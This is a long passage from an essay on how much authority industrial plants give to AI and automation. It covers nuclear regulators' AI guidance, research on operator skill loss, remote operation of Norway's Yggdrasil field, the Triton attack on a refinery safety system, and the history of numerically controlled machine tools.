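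The NRC's scale combines how much the AI decides with how much harm it could do. An AI that ran the air conditioning in a plant's visitor centre without supervision, for example, would fit Level 4 because it decides everything, but also Level 1 because it cannot affect the reactor. The levels do not bind plant owners. The NRC calls them "notional" and says only that higher levels may require greater scrutiny.

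The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later joined NRC in writing *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper separates the two factors and divides AI systems into four regions.

| | People decide, with the AI's help | The AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
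| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: more flexibility in deployment | Region 2: less time for people to correct faults |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in how much time people have to check the AI's output. In Region 3, they can check it before anyone acts on it. In Region 4, they might be able to check it in principle, but not soon enough, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

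Even an AI that seems harmless can affect safety. The regulators describe one that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some of the maintenance. The turbine may then trip more often, which shuts down the reactor and places extra demands on its safety systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant has one such shutdown a year and the safety systems fail once in 100,000 demands. If less maintenance raises shutdowns to three a year and the safety systems stay the same, the expected frequency of shutdowns in which they fail triples.

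The regulators know of no method to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and do not think testing alone can give much assurance for most AI systems. They therefore suggest using simpler, conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators does not commit the other two. NRC also held a workshop that month on how its existing rules apply to AI, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

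### What the regulators ask about people

Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it malfunctions. They learn to trust their gauges because the gauges are predictable and can be checked against each other. With many AI systems, operators have no similar way to see how an input leads to an output.

According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, operators may distrust the AI and second-guess everything it does, or they may trust it completely and stop checking, and so no longer be an effective backup. Too much trust is harder to notice, because a crew that has stopped checking looks much like one with nothing to correct.

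Whenever a machine takes over a function, the regulators want the designer to consider the monitoring work this creates for a person. They ask how much the operator must know, how the operator and the AI will each monitor the AI's performance, and how either will recognise that a person needs to intervene. They also ask how control passes to the person and when it can return to the AI. The question of when control can return is easy to neglect. The factory heating controller, for example, resumed without anyone having to find out what had gone wrong.

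Operators may need displays that show how uncertain the AI is, and alarms for questionable performance. The regulators suggest training operators to recognise an AI failure, take control and later restore the AI, and updating the training if the AI changes in service. They also raise the possibility of moving a function back from the AI to people, which owners rarely plan for when they are trying to save labour.

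These points are sensible, but the regulators do not say how quickly an operator must be able to take over or how often crews should practise. An owner could address every point on paper and still have a crew that could not run the plant without the AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

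She began with the designers. Their mistakes are a major source of operating problems, though they may regard the operator as the unreliable part of the system and try to remove them. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

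The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may start to overshoot too, and must then work out whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Manual control calls for more skill than normal operation because it is usually needed when something is already wrong.

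A small increase in the time an AI runs a process can greatly reduce operators' practice at manual control. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI runs a process for 99% of the year and five crews share the remaining 88 hours equally. Each crew gets about 17.5 hours of manual control. If engineers improve the AI so that it runs the process 99.9% of the time, each crew gets less than two hours. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

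Diagnosis suffers as well. Operators need to understand the process well to deal with unusual faults, and they develop that understanding by using their knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same concern applies at Yokkaichi.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such preparation and must act on minimal information.

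Continuous monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

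A more basic problem arises when the computer has the job because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than an operator can. The operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve the computer's.

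Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the imaginary heated tank, the steam valve is normally 40% open. Suppose scale builds up on the heating coil, and the controller has to open the valve one more percentage point each day to hold 80 °C. The temperature looks normal for 60 days, until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to fall. An operator who has watched only the temperature will think the fault is new, and will have no heating capacity left to correct it. An alarm on unusual valve movement would have given weeks of warning, and Bainbridge recommended automatic monitoring of this kind.

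She still recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Her argument is strongest for plants that cannot simply stop, and for faults that leave people enough time to make a difference but not much more.

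Advisory systems have a similar problem. Bainbridge wrote that operators respond more slowly and less fluently when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking. In one experiment she cited, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. The data-centre operators likewise found Google's recommendations too laborious.

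Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and includes no test of its own. It explains convincingly how supervision could fail, but not how often it does or how much automation is too much.

### Eighteen experiments

Later researchers tested this trade-off, which they named the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. The idea is that more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the 2014 meta-analysis in which their group looked for this pattern in 18 experiments.

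Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only analysed information and one that also recommended an action. The researchers counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage of the task or extended to a later stage. They ranked the arrangements within each experiment by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In the simplest case,

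τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If an experiment has three degrees of automation and performance improves at each step, all three pairs agree and τ is 1. If the two highest degrees swap places in the performance ranking, two pairs agree and one does not, so τ is 1/3. A τ of −1 means that every increase in automation lowered the result.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
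|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task after the breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. Some experiments measured it with questions, and others inferred it from mistakes, such as following bad advice. The averages support the lumberjack effect, though the results for workload and awareness varied a lot between experiments. In two experiments, people reported a much higher workload with more automation.

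These correlations show how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far they moved. Owners need the size of the effect too. If automation gains *G* on each day it works, loses an extra *L* on each day it fails, and fails on a share *p* of days, it is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

In a made-up example, if automation gains $1,000 a day and each failure causes an extra loss of $200,000, the automation pays for itself if it fails less often than about once in 200 days. Such an average is a poor basis for a decision when the loss could include a damaged reactor.

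The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, which suggests that the danger increases sharply once people stop choosing the action themselves. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown.

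If the boundary is real, it lies between reporting a problem and selecting a response, not between advisory mode and direct control. A program that recommends which pump to start has already selected an action, even if a person must approve it and press the button, so NRC's Level 2 would be on the riskier side. An assistant that reports falling flow and a probable pump failure, but leaves the choice of response to the crew, would be on the safer side.

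The main weakness of the meta-analysis is that students took part in all but four of the experiments. A student who learned a task that morning has little skill to lose and no experience of rare faults. Reactor operators train for such faults and work in crews, so the effect could be smaller for them.

### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four older simulator studies from nuclear power to see whether the pattern held for professionals. Three came from the Halden laboratory in Norway and one from a simulator at the French electricity company EDF.

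In the most highly automated study, from 2009, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of its power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track of the plant. They flagged 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators had kept track, and had experts examine the 17. They concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with less automation, because the study also varied staffing, displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.

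The oldest study, from 1998, showed how hard it can be to assign a level of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce their classification from simulator records. These showed how many controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active, for how long, and how much people had done by hand. Depending on the formula they used, Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification. The NRC's levels would presumably be hard to apply to a whole control room for the same reason.

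The other two studies, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task and can carry out some of the steps. In the study on the EDF simulator, automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Participants worked alone rather than in crews, and they did not have to use the system.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reports a fuller test, which appears to be the second of the 2002 experiments. Eight licensed crews carried out realistic procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Each crew worked manually and with three different degrees of procedure automation, in turn.

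Awareness rose as automation increased, although the meta-analysis implied it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

The evidence for the rise in awareness is not very strong, because the p-value reported in the 2018 slides is 0.05, right at the usual threshold. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when automation was higher, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

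### Whether it was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms. The most serious is that the experiment tested a valve in the pressure relief system that failed to close, while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself disappears or gives bad advice. Working automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so finding no harm in this experiment does not contradict the effect.

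They also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which plant measurements were important at a given moment, but not whether they knew the current values. An operator may know that a relief valve's position is crucial and still believe the valve is closed when it is open.

The experiment did not measure routine performance either, so it could not show whether automation helped in normal operation and hurt after a failure. Wickens and colleagues thought the researchers had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings and doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference.

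Experiments with few crews can miss real effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each crew responds to a fault both with and without automation, and the difference between its two response times varies across crews with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. With eight crews, the average difference has a margin of error of about 33 seconds, so a real delay of 25 seconds would probably go undetected. With 32 crews, the margin falls to about 14 seconds, but few laboratories could recruit that many licensed crews.

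Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their sceptical conclusion. They had already defended the measure of awareness in the earlier slides, since it had responded to changes in the scenarios. They also compared six studies in complex settings, including two of their own. Five of the six measured situation awareness, and in none of those did it clearly fall as automation increased. That pattern is more persuasive than any single result, although small samples could explain some of it.

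The criticism about what failed seems decisive for the 2019 experiment. The experiment shows that procedure automation did no detectable harm to eight trained crews while the automation was working. That is useful to know, but Bainbridge was worried about a different situation. The meta-analysis is better evidence on breakdowns, but most of its participants were not professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

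Neither side tested modern AI, which can fail in a way the experiments hardly covered, by giving fluent, plausible advice that is wrong. A crew can easily notice when a computerised procedure crashes, but this kind of advice gives them no obvious moment to take over.

A better experiment would give licensed crews an AI adviser that is usually right and occasionally wrong, without telling them when. Researchers would measure routine performance and how long crews take to notice the bad advice, and would ask crews about current plant conditions rather than how important those conditions are in general. A comparison group would receive only the AI's diagnosis and choose the action itself. If that group caught more of the errors, the boundary found in the meta-analysis would matter for professionals too.

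### What a supervisor needs

An owner who relies on human supervision should be able to show that the operator can work out what the AI has been doing and respond within the process safety time. Where that is impossible, automatic equipment has to stabilise the plant before the operator decides what to do next.

Operators need measurements that are independent of the AI, and they also need to see how hard the controls are working. For example, they need to see the position of the steam valve as well as the tank's temperature. Slides hosted by NASA recommend making automation more transparent so that its failures cause fewer problems. That is plausible, but the 2014 meta-analysis found no clear benefit from better displays, perhaps because it included too few experiments to detect one.

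Practice is the requirement that a well-performing AI is most likely to erode. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that would be absurd. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to include general problem-solving as well as set responses. Training operators to work with AI should also include cases in which the plant is working normally and the AI is wrong.

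The operator also needs the power to intervene, and a switch alone does not provide it. If a rule let any operator stop the AI without asking, and without being blamed for a false alarm, phone calls like those at Yokkaichi would be unnecessary. Stopping the AI must also leave the plant in a condition that a person or a conventional controller can handle.

Supervision with all of this is expensive, because the owner pays for simulator time, extra instruments and perhaps some lost efficiency during manual operation, even though the AI is supposed to reduce costs. If the owner will not pay, it is safer to give the AI less authority or rely on independent automatic protection than to count on a person who cannot do the job.

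## Network connections: the Yggdrasil oil and gas field and the Triton attack

Yggdrasil is an oil and gas field in the North Sea, more than 150 km off the Norwegian coast. The oil company Aker BP has designed it so that operators will run it from a control room on shore in Stavanger, whereas nuclear operators work beside the reactor they supervise.

Remote operation at that distance depends on network connections to sensors, valves and machines. These connections do not lead to autonomy by themselves, even though software that can read every gauge and reach every valve has the means to run the plant.

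### What a connection adds

Suppose the owner of the imaginary heated tank connects it to an office in town. A networked level gauge lets the office staff see the tank's level, and a motor on the inlet valve gives them write access. With both, the owner no longer needs to keep anyone at the tank. Either a person or a program could still decide when to close the valve.

Collecting data does not by itself allow anyone to control equipment. Aker BP is testing an inspection robot on Fenris, an unmanned platform elsewhere in the North Sea, to collect data without sending people there (Offshore, *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform*). Operators may use the data to make better decisions, or developers may use it to train a model that makes those decisions instead.

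Write access can also serve either a person or a program, so a crane that a person drives from shore has a complete connection but no autonomy. Beckman (2024), in *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management*, interviewed Lars Høier, then in charge of the project at Aker BP, who said that a supplier was building seven cranes for Yggdrasil and another Aker BP development, Valhall PWP-Fenris. Onshore staff in Stavanger would operate five of them remotely, he said.

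People who are moved off a site may still make all the same decisions from elsewhere. Aker BP has run another platform, Ivar Aasen, from the city of Trondheim since January 2019. Offshore Engineer's *Ivar Aasen Now Operated from Land* reports that the company built two identical control rooms, one on the platform and one on land. People on land supervise the platform, which still has a crew.

Equipment can also have authority without an outside connection. The tank's float switch works without a network, and at Yokkaichi the AI took over two valves while the operators were still on site.

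Connections do make autonomy cheaper, though. They supply data for training a model, and once the owner has motorised the valves for remote operators, software can move them too. Høier described remote control of the cranes as a first step towards loading and unloading without manual intervention. Yggdrasil is a good test of this argument because it will have many sensors, extensive write access and very few people on site.

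### Three platforms and a room in Stavanger

Yggdrasil has not yet produced oil. Aker BP's *Third quarter 2026 results* (2026), published on 29 October, reports that the upper parts of two platforms, Munin and Hugin B, and all the major seabed components are in place. Crews are connecting and testing the equipment, and the company expects first production in the summer of 2027.

Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, audited the control room and its systems from 26 to 29 May. Its report (Havtil, 2026) describes the planned division of the field.

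| Part of the field | Function | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hugin A | Production, drilling and living quarters | Staffed for the first years; Aker BP hopes later to leave it empty for four weeks in every six |
| Hugin B | Wellheads | Normally none |
| Munin | Production | None, except during visits |
| Seabed installations | Wells and pipelines | None |
| Stavanger | Control and monitoring of the whole field | Eventually two control room operators, with support staff nearby |

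People on Hugin A can monitor the field, but staff in Stavanger will normally do all the monitoring and control. Munin has no living quarters, lifeboats or helicopter deck, according to Kristian Bay Næss, Aker BP's head of operations for the field, in *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), an article from the shipbuilder Ulstein. Workers will live on a ship during planned visits and cross to the platform by gangway. Only one other field on the Norwegian shelf, Oseberg H, works in a similar way, according to Havtil's *Aker BP* (2026), a report on a separate audit of Munin.

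An unstaffed platform also needs equipment that rarely requires repair. On Munin, Havtil criticised exposed earthing connections that could corrode or be damaged, because the rules require a design that minimises maintenance and visits. More sensors might reveal a corroded connection sooner, but someone would still have to sail out and replace it.

### What is automatic and what people decide

Høier called Yggdrasil's control system conventional. It differs from a traditional one mainly in having more surveillance and more equipment that operators can move remotely.

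Much of the new automation consists of sequences, which are programmed series of steps that an operator starts from the control room. Aker BP had identified about 1,800 of them by the time of the audit, mostly for work on wells. A simplified, imaginary sequence for opening a well might run as follows:

1. Check that the valves further along the pipe are open.
2. Let the pressure equalise on both sides of the well's main valve, and then open it.
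3. Increase the flow in small steps, waiting after each one until the pressure is steady.
4. If a reading leaves its permitted range, close the well and alert the operator.

Engineers write the steps of a "one-button start-up" in advance, so it is conventional automation and would count as Level 0 on the NRC's scale, although the name suggests more independence. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the decision to open the well is at Level 1, because a person makes it and leaves only the execution to the computer.

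AI has a smaller role at first. Næss says in Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations for the Minister* that AI agents will help with maintenance and planning from the first day, and that the company aims for a high degree of autonomous operation in the long term. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that AI will give planners and operators recommendations, such as warnings of unusual readings and ranked lists of tasks, and that people should keep the final authority in industrial uses of AI. Both men have an interest in presenting the project well, but the initial role they describe is modest for companies that are promoting AI.

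Yggdrasil, one of the most connected fields in Norway, will therefore give AI less authority over its process at start-up than the plant at Yokkaichi does. Its connections will mostly carry people's decisions and programmed steps.

### Two operators for the whole field

The plan to have two operators depends on the sequences working well. Havtil found four breaches of the regulations. They concerned a function for emergency disconnection, the approval of the sequences, the analysis behind the control room's design, and the involvement of employees' representatives.

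Aker BP had tested individual sequences in a simulator, which Havtil considered useful for finding errors early. But the company had not tested how operators would cope with several sequences running at once. Staff told the auditors that sequences should be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state, but the company had passed on these criteria mostly by word of mouth.

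Testing them one by one leaves a large gap. With 1,800 sequences, the number of possible pairs is

1,800 × 1,799 / 2 = 1,619,100.

Most of these pairs would concern separate wells and never affect each other, so nobody needs to test them all. But the company needs a rule for which sequences may run together and how many an operator can follow. Suppose each sequence needs three minutes of attention in every ten. An operator can follow three at a time, but a fourth would bring the total to twelve minutes in every ten, even if all four worked perfectly.

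A 2025 workload analysis had already found that the operators' job could be mentally demanding and that their tasks could conflict. It assumed that the new digital tools would work as intended. If some of them failed, the job would be harder, because the same two people would have to both run the field and deal with the failed tools.

The order of the work is also a problem. Aker BP had already built the control room and decided on the staffing, but its last full review of the room, from 2024, barely covered the new digital systems, and it planned the next review for after the platforms were in operation. Havtil's auditors could clearly hear conversations from the neighbouring work areas, and Aker BP had not analysed the noise. Aker BP's safety representatives had not taken part in assessing how the new systems together would affect the operators.

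These findings came about a year before production, so Aker BP had time to act on them. In a summary of the audit, Havtil (2026) asked the company to explain by 31 August how it would deal with them. The findings show that the company had not yet demonstrated that two operators are enough, though they don't show that two are too few.

### When the link fails

An operator in Stavanger cannot control a platform that no longer receives commands. Havtil warned that losing power or communications could directly affect the ability to monitor and control the platforms and bring them to a safe state. Yggdrasil also gets its electricity from land, and Aker BP has already switched on that supply (Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil*).

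If the Ivar Aasen platform lost its link to the control room in Trondheim, former control room operators who had taken other jobs on the platform would take over. To stay in practice, they were to work regular periods in the Trondheim control room, according to Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløysinga for Ivar Aasen* (2018). The new operators on land were to spend several weeks a year offshore to maintain their knowledge of the equipment.

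Munin normally has nobody on board who could take over, so its equipment must be able to reach a safe state without help from Stavanger. This requires some local autonomy, which can be very simple. For example, hydraulic pressure may hold a valve open against a spring. If the pressure is lost, the spring closes the valve without any software having to diagnose the cause.

In Norway, Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* requires the shutdown system to work independently of other systems and to enter or maintain a safe condition if a fault prevents it from functioning. Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system* requires a separate system that protects the process equipment at two independent levels, so that a single fault cannot disable both. Aker BP told the auditors that Yggdrasil's process shutdown functions use neither the normal process controls nor the seabed measuring instruments.

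The rules also require the staffed control centre to have a manual shutdown function that works without the programmable parts of the shutdown system. In 2018, Havtil found that Aker BP had not planned one for the control room in Trondheim. Only people on the platform could use such a function, so an operator on land who saw the programmable system fail would have had to ask someone offshore to act.

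Workers had raised similar worries at Valhall, a North Sea field that BP then ran. NOIA's *Offshore oil industry experiments with remote control* reports a survey in which 69% of a union's members at the field felt less safe after BP changed where it controlled the wells, and none felt safer. A union official feared hacking and loss of communication. The Norwegian labour ministry still upheld the regulator's approval, reasoning that the offshore control room could always carry out a controlled shutdown. That argument would not work for Munin when nobody is on board.

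A platform does not always need to shut down the moment it loses contact. Suppose a link drops 40 times a year, and 30 of those interruptions last less than a minute, eight last between one and ten minutes, and two last longer. The platform would stop ten times a year if it shut down after one minute without contact, but only twice if it waited ten minutes.

During the wait, local control loops can still hold their setpoints and safety systems can react to dangerous readings, but nobody responds to slower problems, such as a gradually clogging filter. Software on the platform could switch to a second filter, or reduce production to a rate the plant can safely hold for several hours. Koch wrote that a single mistake in a shutdown or restart could mean losing up to a week of production, so an owner has good reason to want such software.

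The strongest case that remote operation leads to autonomy is that the risk of losing the connection creates a demand for decisions made on the platform itself. Simple equipment is enough to reach a safe state, but continuing to produce without contact may need software that can diagnose faults.

Munin may also have to stay safe without repairs for longer than an operator on a staffed platform would expect. The planned limit for using the ship's gangway there was 40 knots of wind, and Havtil criticised Aker BP for not setting limits for waves and currents as well. If a storm keeps the ship away, nobody can make repairs on board, however good the data in Stavanger are.

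### The people who manage the network

A survey from Finland suggests that companies are cautious about letting AI change the network itself. The IT supplier Advania surveyed the industrial network market in 2026 and found that AI had very little independent authority over these networks. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, told the Finnish electronics magazine ETN in November that he knew of no Finnish industrial network that AI changes without human approval.

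Companies already use AI to monitor networks, find problems and plan changes. According to Lindfors, companies want the AI to explain what it proposes, why, and what the risks are. A person then makes the change or lets the AI carry it out, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. Some critical plants require a second expert to check even changes that a person has planned.

The survey is weak evidence about AI in factories generally, because Advania sells network services, ETN gives no sample size, and Lindfors was describing the cases he had heard of. His remark also concerns only the settings that determine how devices communicate, not process control. A plant could let an AI choose its temperatures while forbidding it to change network settings.

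That difference is justified because an operator can usually correct a poor temperature setpoint over the network, while a poor network setting may cut off the connection needed to correct it. Lindfors wants AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. For a remote platform, the plan would have to rely on something on the platform itself, such as a timer that restores the old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within five minutes.

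Lindfors expects companies to begin with tasks whose consequences they can control, and to relax the limits as the AI proves reliable. AI would then gain authority over the network in stages, as it did with the cooling systems and the column at Yokkaichi. But a mistake in a shared network can affect every process connected to it, so success with one process is a poor guide to how much authority an AI should have over the network.

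### Triton

The shutdown systems at Yggdrasil protect against lost communication only if the network cannot be used to disable them. In 2017, attackers compromised a safety system of this kind at a refinery outside the United States. In March 2022, the US Department of Justice made public an indictment that described the attack and charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. No court has tried the case.

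According to the department, the attackers put malicious software, known as Triton, on a safety system made by Schneider Electric. They intended the system to appear to work normally while no longer protecting the refinery. Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety system twice shut the refinery down automatically. No explosion or toxic release followed.

The safety controllers were separate devices from the normal controls, as they should be, but this separation did not protect the refinery from attackers who could reach the safety controllers over the network. The protection in the British petrol unit described earlier failed because it shared equipment with the controls, while at the refinery it shared a network path with them.

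Losing independence in this way can undo most of the benefit of a second system. Suppose the normal controls cause a dangerous situation once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, an accident occurs about once in 1,000 years. If an intruder who can reach both systems causes a dangerous situation and disables the protection once in 100 years, accidents from that cause alone are ten times as frequent, however reliable each device is in normal use.

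The refinery shut down because its safety controllers are designed to stop the process when they detect a fault in themselves. The Norwegian rule is based on the same principle. That principle worked against flawed malicious software but would offer much less protection against software that caused no fault, so the two shutdowns do not prove that the design was secure.

AI may also help attackers. In October 2026, AI models achieved all eight attack objectives that the consultancy Booz Allen set them in an isolated industrial test laboratory, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

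The risk of intrusion gives owners a reason to limit what any remote program can do, even a useful one. An optimiser that only advises can work from data sent out of the plant through a one-way connection. If it also sends setpoints back, the owner has to protect the incoming connection for as long as the optimiser is in use. A small energy saving may not justify that effort, even if the optimiser never makes a mistake.

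### Authority on the site and authority at a distance

When a site is unstaffed, the equipment there must handle whatever cannot wait for people to arrive or for the link to recover. The owner has more reason to give that equipment authority when outages are long, visits are difficult and stopping the process is expensive. The owner has less reason to give authority to software at the other end of the link, because the link can fail and intruders could use it.

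How far the software runs from the valves matters more here than the Purdue level engineers assign it. The building controller that learns on its own device could keep working through an internet failure, while Google's cooling AI runs in the cloud and has to hand control back to the local rules. Local software still needs protection, because engineers usually want to update it remotely and Triton shows that attackers outside the plant may be able to reach a device inside it.

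A sensible arrangement for Yggdrasil would let software on the platforms keep the process steady within narrow limits during an outage and leave changes of plan to Stavanger. The emergency shutdown system should reject any command that could prevent it from acting, whether from the local software or an AI on shore. An AI in Stavanger could then recommend production targets, and later perhaps set them. The platforms would check each target against their own limits. If the link failed or an intruder sent a false target, the worst result should be lost production.

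## Automatic machine tools: design choice or technical trend

Owners of similar chemical plants give AI very different amounts of authority, which suggests that they have a choice. But they may have less choice than this suggests if competitors, suppliers or the technology itself push every plant in the same direction. Historians have argued at length about how much choice owners had with an older technology, the automatic machine tool.

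A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to a required shape. Until the 1940s a machinist usually guided it with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. Factories use these machines mostly for small batches, so an automatic version had to switch easily from one part to another. Engineers had learned from gunfire control in the Second World War how to make a machine follow electrical signals. The harder problem was recording the right movements on tape.

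### Two ways to cut a template

The Parsons Corporation in Michigan made helicopter rotor blades. It checked each blade against about twenty templates, metal gauges whose curved edges had to match the blade at different places along its length. *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), by the historian David Noble, describes how the company made the templates. Toolmakers calculated 17 points along a curve two feet (61 cm) long, joined the points by hand with a drawing guide, cut the metal roughly and filed it down to the line. Errors of 0.02 inches (0.5 mm) sometimes occurred.

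One way to automate such a job was record-playback, which General Electric (GE) demonstrated in 1947. A machinist cut the first template while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machine then replayed the tape to cut copies. GE's system reproduced movements to within about 0.001 inches, so if the first template was 0.02 inches out, the copies could be up to 0.021 inches out unless someone corrected the tape.

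John Parsons, the company's president, took the other way, which became known as numerical control. His engineers used an IBM calculating machine to work out 200 points on the curve instead of 17. At each point, an operator drilled a hole that just touched the curve, and a toolmaker then filed off the small ridges between the holes. If the holes have radius *R* and their centres are a distance *s* apart, the ridges on a nearly straight edge have a height of about

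s² / 8R.

Halving the distance between the holes leaves ridges a quarter as high, so calculating more points in the office greatly reduced the filing needed in the workshop. The tolerance improved from 0.009 inches with 17 points to 0.001 inches with 200.

At first, an operator read the coordinates from a printed list and moved the machine table by hand. Parsons proposed using punched cards to control the table instead. The US Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, and he brought in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

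| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the movements come from | A machinist cuts the first part | A programmer calculates the path from the drawing |
| What a new shape requires | A skilled machinist and time on a machine | A programmer and, for complicated shapes, a computer |
| What limits the shape | What a machinist or a tracing device can cut | What the programmer can calculate and the machine can cut |
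| Typical source of error | A slip in the first cut, repeated in every copy | A wrong number, or a tool that has worn since the calculation |

Numerical control suits the rotor-blade templates. All twenty are different and the factory needs few copies of each, so it would rarely replay a recording. Recording makes more sense for a simple bracket that a workshop makes in batches of fifty, several times a year.

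### Noble's case against technical merit alone

By the 1960s numerical control had won and record-playback had almost disappeared. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) argued that this happened mainly because of military funding and managers' wish to control their workers, not simply because numerical control was the better technology.

Noble calculated that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. For several years the machine-tool builders showed little interest, and only one invested its own money in the technology. In 1955 the Air Force changed the specifications for its stockpile of machine tools to require numerical control, when the only complete numerically controlled machine was in the MIT laboratory. It also paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories. The builders' spending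 on research and development rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

Military needs shaped the programming too. Douglas Ross, an MIT engineer, developed a general language called APT that could describe tool movements along up to five axes. The Air Force liked APT because a program could move between machines and between contractors. But APT needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers, and for years it was unreliable. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, and their staff resisted switching to APT. Senior managers overruled them because the companies wanted Air Force contracts. Noble thought that for about a decade the APT standard held back simpler languages that small workshops could have used.

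Noble's evidence on managers' motives comes largely from the engineers who built and sold the equipment. One machinery engineer told GE's team what he wanted from a machine: "Do what I say, not what I do." A GE consulting engineer told Noble that recording left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, while numerical control shifted that power to management. GE had lost a bitter strike in 1946, shortly before it began the project, and machinists were among the union's leaders. Managers also wanted to end "pacing", the workers' practice of holding output at a rate they set themselves.

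GE's magnetic-tape control could accept tapes made either by recording at the machine or by computer, and the early manual described both methods. GE later removed the section on recording from the manual. The equipment could still record, so in this case no technical obstacle explains why customers stopped doing it.

A third design offered an alternative to recording a machinist or having a programmer work in an office. F. P. Caruthers, an engineer on Long Island, built a control called Specialmatic, which the operator programmed at the machine. The operator inserted ready-made metal keys, each representing one operation, in the order the part required, and set speeds with dials. An engineer at Gisholt, a machine-tool company that considered the system, listed among its drawbacks that the operator chose the sequence and speeds and that management did not get close control of production.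 Caruthers saw these features as advantages. He tried to interest the car workers' union in the system, without success.

### What recording could not do

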